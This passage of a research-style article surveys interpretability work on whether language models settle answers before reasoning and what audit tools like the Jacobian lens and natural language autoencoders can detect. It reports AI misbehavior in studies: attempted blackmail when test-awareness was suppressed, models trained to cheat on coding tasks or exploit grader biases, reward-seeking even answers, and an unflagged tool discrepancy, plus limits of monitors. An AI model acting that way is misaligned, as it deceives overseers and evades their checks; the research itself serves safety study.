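*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested two of these categories in Gemma 2 9B. Steering could transfer the register, or manner, of one kind of refusal to requests for the model's system prompt. Removing the features aligned with one category's direction mainly reduced refusals in that category, so these features affect whether the model refuses as well as how. This is compatible with a shared core if a model has several partly independent routes to a refusal, because strengthening any one route would be enough to produce a refusal, while removing one would leave the others.

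A model's judgment that a request is harmful also seems to be separate from its decision to refuse. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. A model can represent a request as harmful and comply anyway. A monitor can use the first direction to detect how the model judged the request, but it needs the second to predict whether the model will refuse.

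### Answers settled before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model recommending a kettle has settled on the Arbel before it starts to compare prices and capacities, the comparison justifies the choice but did not produce it. A reader who trusts the comparison will misjudge what would change the recommendation.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' decisions to call a tool, such as a search function, or answer without one. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model began its answer, and in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Steering the model along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing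 against it.

These models had committed to a class of action, since the decision to call a tool does not determine the query. Steering reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions. Where it reversed only 7 percent, the probe may have found a signal that predicts the decision but that the model hardly used to make it.

A probe for an answer might only be detecting the token that will express it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using yes-or-no questions whose options are randomly labeled "(A)" and "(B)". At the last token before the reasoning, the researchers subtract the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". They then measure how closely the activation for a new question aligns with the resulting direction. Since "yes" is sometimes A and sometimes B, a probe that tracked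 the letter would do no better than chance, so the method looks for an answer at the level of meaning.

In other cases a model seems to settle on one specific output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while it read the problem, and they influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did. An observer who could read this commitment would have predicted the exact number.

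Early versions of the same model sometimes replied in Russian, or another foreign language, to an English prompt. In five such transcripts, descriptions of the activations mentioned the eventual language long before the reply began. A commitment to Russian drastically narrows the vocabulary but doesn't indicate the content of the answer. The researchers traced the behavior to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

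Some models do not settle on a decision before they start reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that can act or abstain, using a probe to predict its decision from its activations at four points in its reasoning. The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the score was still between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. It rose to 0.976 only at the end. The paper warns that by then the activations may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written.

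A second difficulty is that reasoning often mentions several candidates. Before a model writes "Corvane lasts longer, but Arbel is cheaper", a probe that outputs "Corvane" may have found the brand the model will mention next rather than the one it will recommend. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that the next mention was a strong competing explanation for the probe's output on two sets of reasoning problems. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the final answer was the dominant explanation in Qwen3-8B, and the probe could read it before the model had written any option. Even there, the paper doesn't count a readable answer as evidence of when the model committed to it. Interventions such as steering tool calls are better evidence.

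### What audits could and couldn't read

Anthropic has audited its models before release using the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words an activation makes a model more likely to write, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences. The results so far suggest that these tools are better at identifying what kind of thing a model is doing than at predicting what it will write.

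In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, before the model began its reply, the lens displayed words including "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet in 180 runs of such scenarios, the model never attempted blackmail. The model had represented an option without committing to it, so a monitor that treated "leverage" as a plan would have raised a false alarm almost every time.

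The lens also displayed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So its recognition of the test had been one cause of its good behavior, though it still declined to blackmail in most runs, often on ethical grounds.

Another experiment compared a normal model with versions that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "trick" and "secretly" ranked highly in the lens output at the start of the cheating versions' replies, and almost never did for the normal model. Half of the requests mentioned no tests, so there was nothing specific to cheat on. The lens apparently detected a disposition to cheat, which could help an auditor decide which model to investigate but wouldn't identify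 a faulty line of code. The words also appeared in a version that had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practiced it, so they may partly reflect those documents.

Natural language autoencoders have been tested more directly. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade models during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive behind dozens of such habits without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

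The autoencoders helped the auditor find the general motive but did not significantly increase the number of individual habits it found. Whether the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the motive or the habits depended partly on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the biases of grading systems in general. Those from two thirds of the way through did not, but they often named particular biases. An auditor who reads only one layer could therefore mistake how specific the descriptions are at that layer for how specific the model's commitment is.

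A monitor meant to catch a class of action doesn't need to predict the exact wording. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. The probes respond to an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, so they can flag it without predicting which flaw the model will exploit. Similarly, a probe for "about to name a brand" would be more useful to the kettle shop than one for "Arbel".

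Anthropic's interpretability team is working on a similar kind of monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to research that could help with safety within 18 months, including inspecting activations directly for misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such techniques, partly out of concern that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their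 limits as poorly understood.

In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version of the Jacobian lens that discards activations that produce noisy readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This would help researchers read a model's plan, but the lens still outputs a ranked list of words, so a planned category can still look like a planned word.

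### From couplets to long tasks

Most of the word-level evidence comes from couplets, the choice between "a" and "an", and short answers, where a plan has to last for only a few tokens. An agent that researches kettles and then orders one may take hundreds of steps. Its notes and the pages it has opened will guide much of what it does, and each new page can change which kettle it chooses. We can therefore infer little from "rabbit" being active at a line break about whether such an agent had picked a kettle before it compared prices.

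Researchers who build these tools share the concern. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its turn toward more practical work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team as referring to behavior that involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

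The same tests can be run on long tasks, though the results may differ. For example, if an agent orders different kettles in two runs, researchers could copy activations from the first run into the second before the agent opens its first page. If the agent then orders the first run's kettle, but from whichever shop is cheapest, it had settled on a product but not on the exact purchase. If it orders some third kettle, the copied activations may have carried only a category, such as steel kettles, or disrupted the original choice. Repeating the test with the agent's notes held fixed would show whether the commitment lasted in the activations or survived only because the agent had written it down.

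The experiments on tool calls are a small version of this. One of the more encouraging results concerns a class of outputs instead of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even one. The description of its activations mentioned the reward and indicated that the model was still weighing odd and even answers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the change into a steering vector and applied it at a single token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than a random vector of the same kind did. In the couplet experiment, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have just promoted that word. The edit in the odd-number experiment didn't include a number,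 so the vector must have acted on something that came before the choice of a number.

In a long task, it is hard to know which positions to read. An autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe one activation, so reading every position takes too much compute. In the audits, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens per transcript. If a commitment is readable at 1 percent of positions, a sample of that size has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. Sampling may partly explain why, in the blackmail test, the autoencoders detected awareness of being tested less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's output. It can't be the whole explanation, because even the descriptions of tokens next to those explicit statements didn't mention it.
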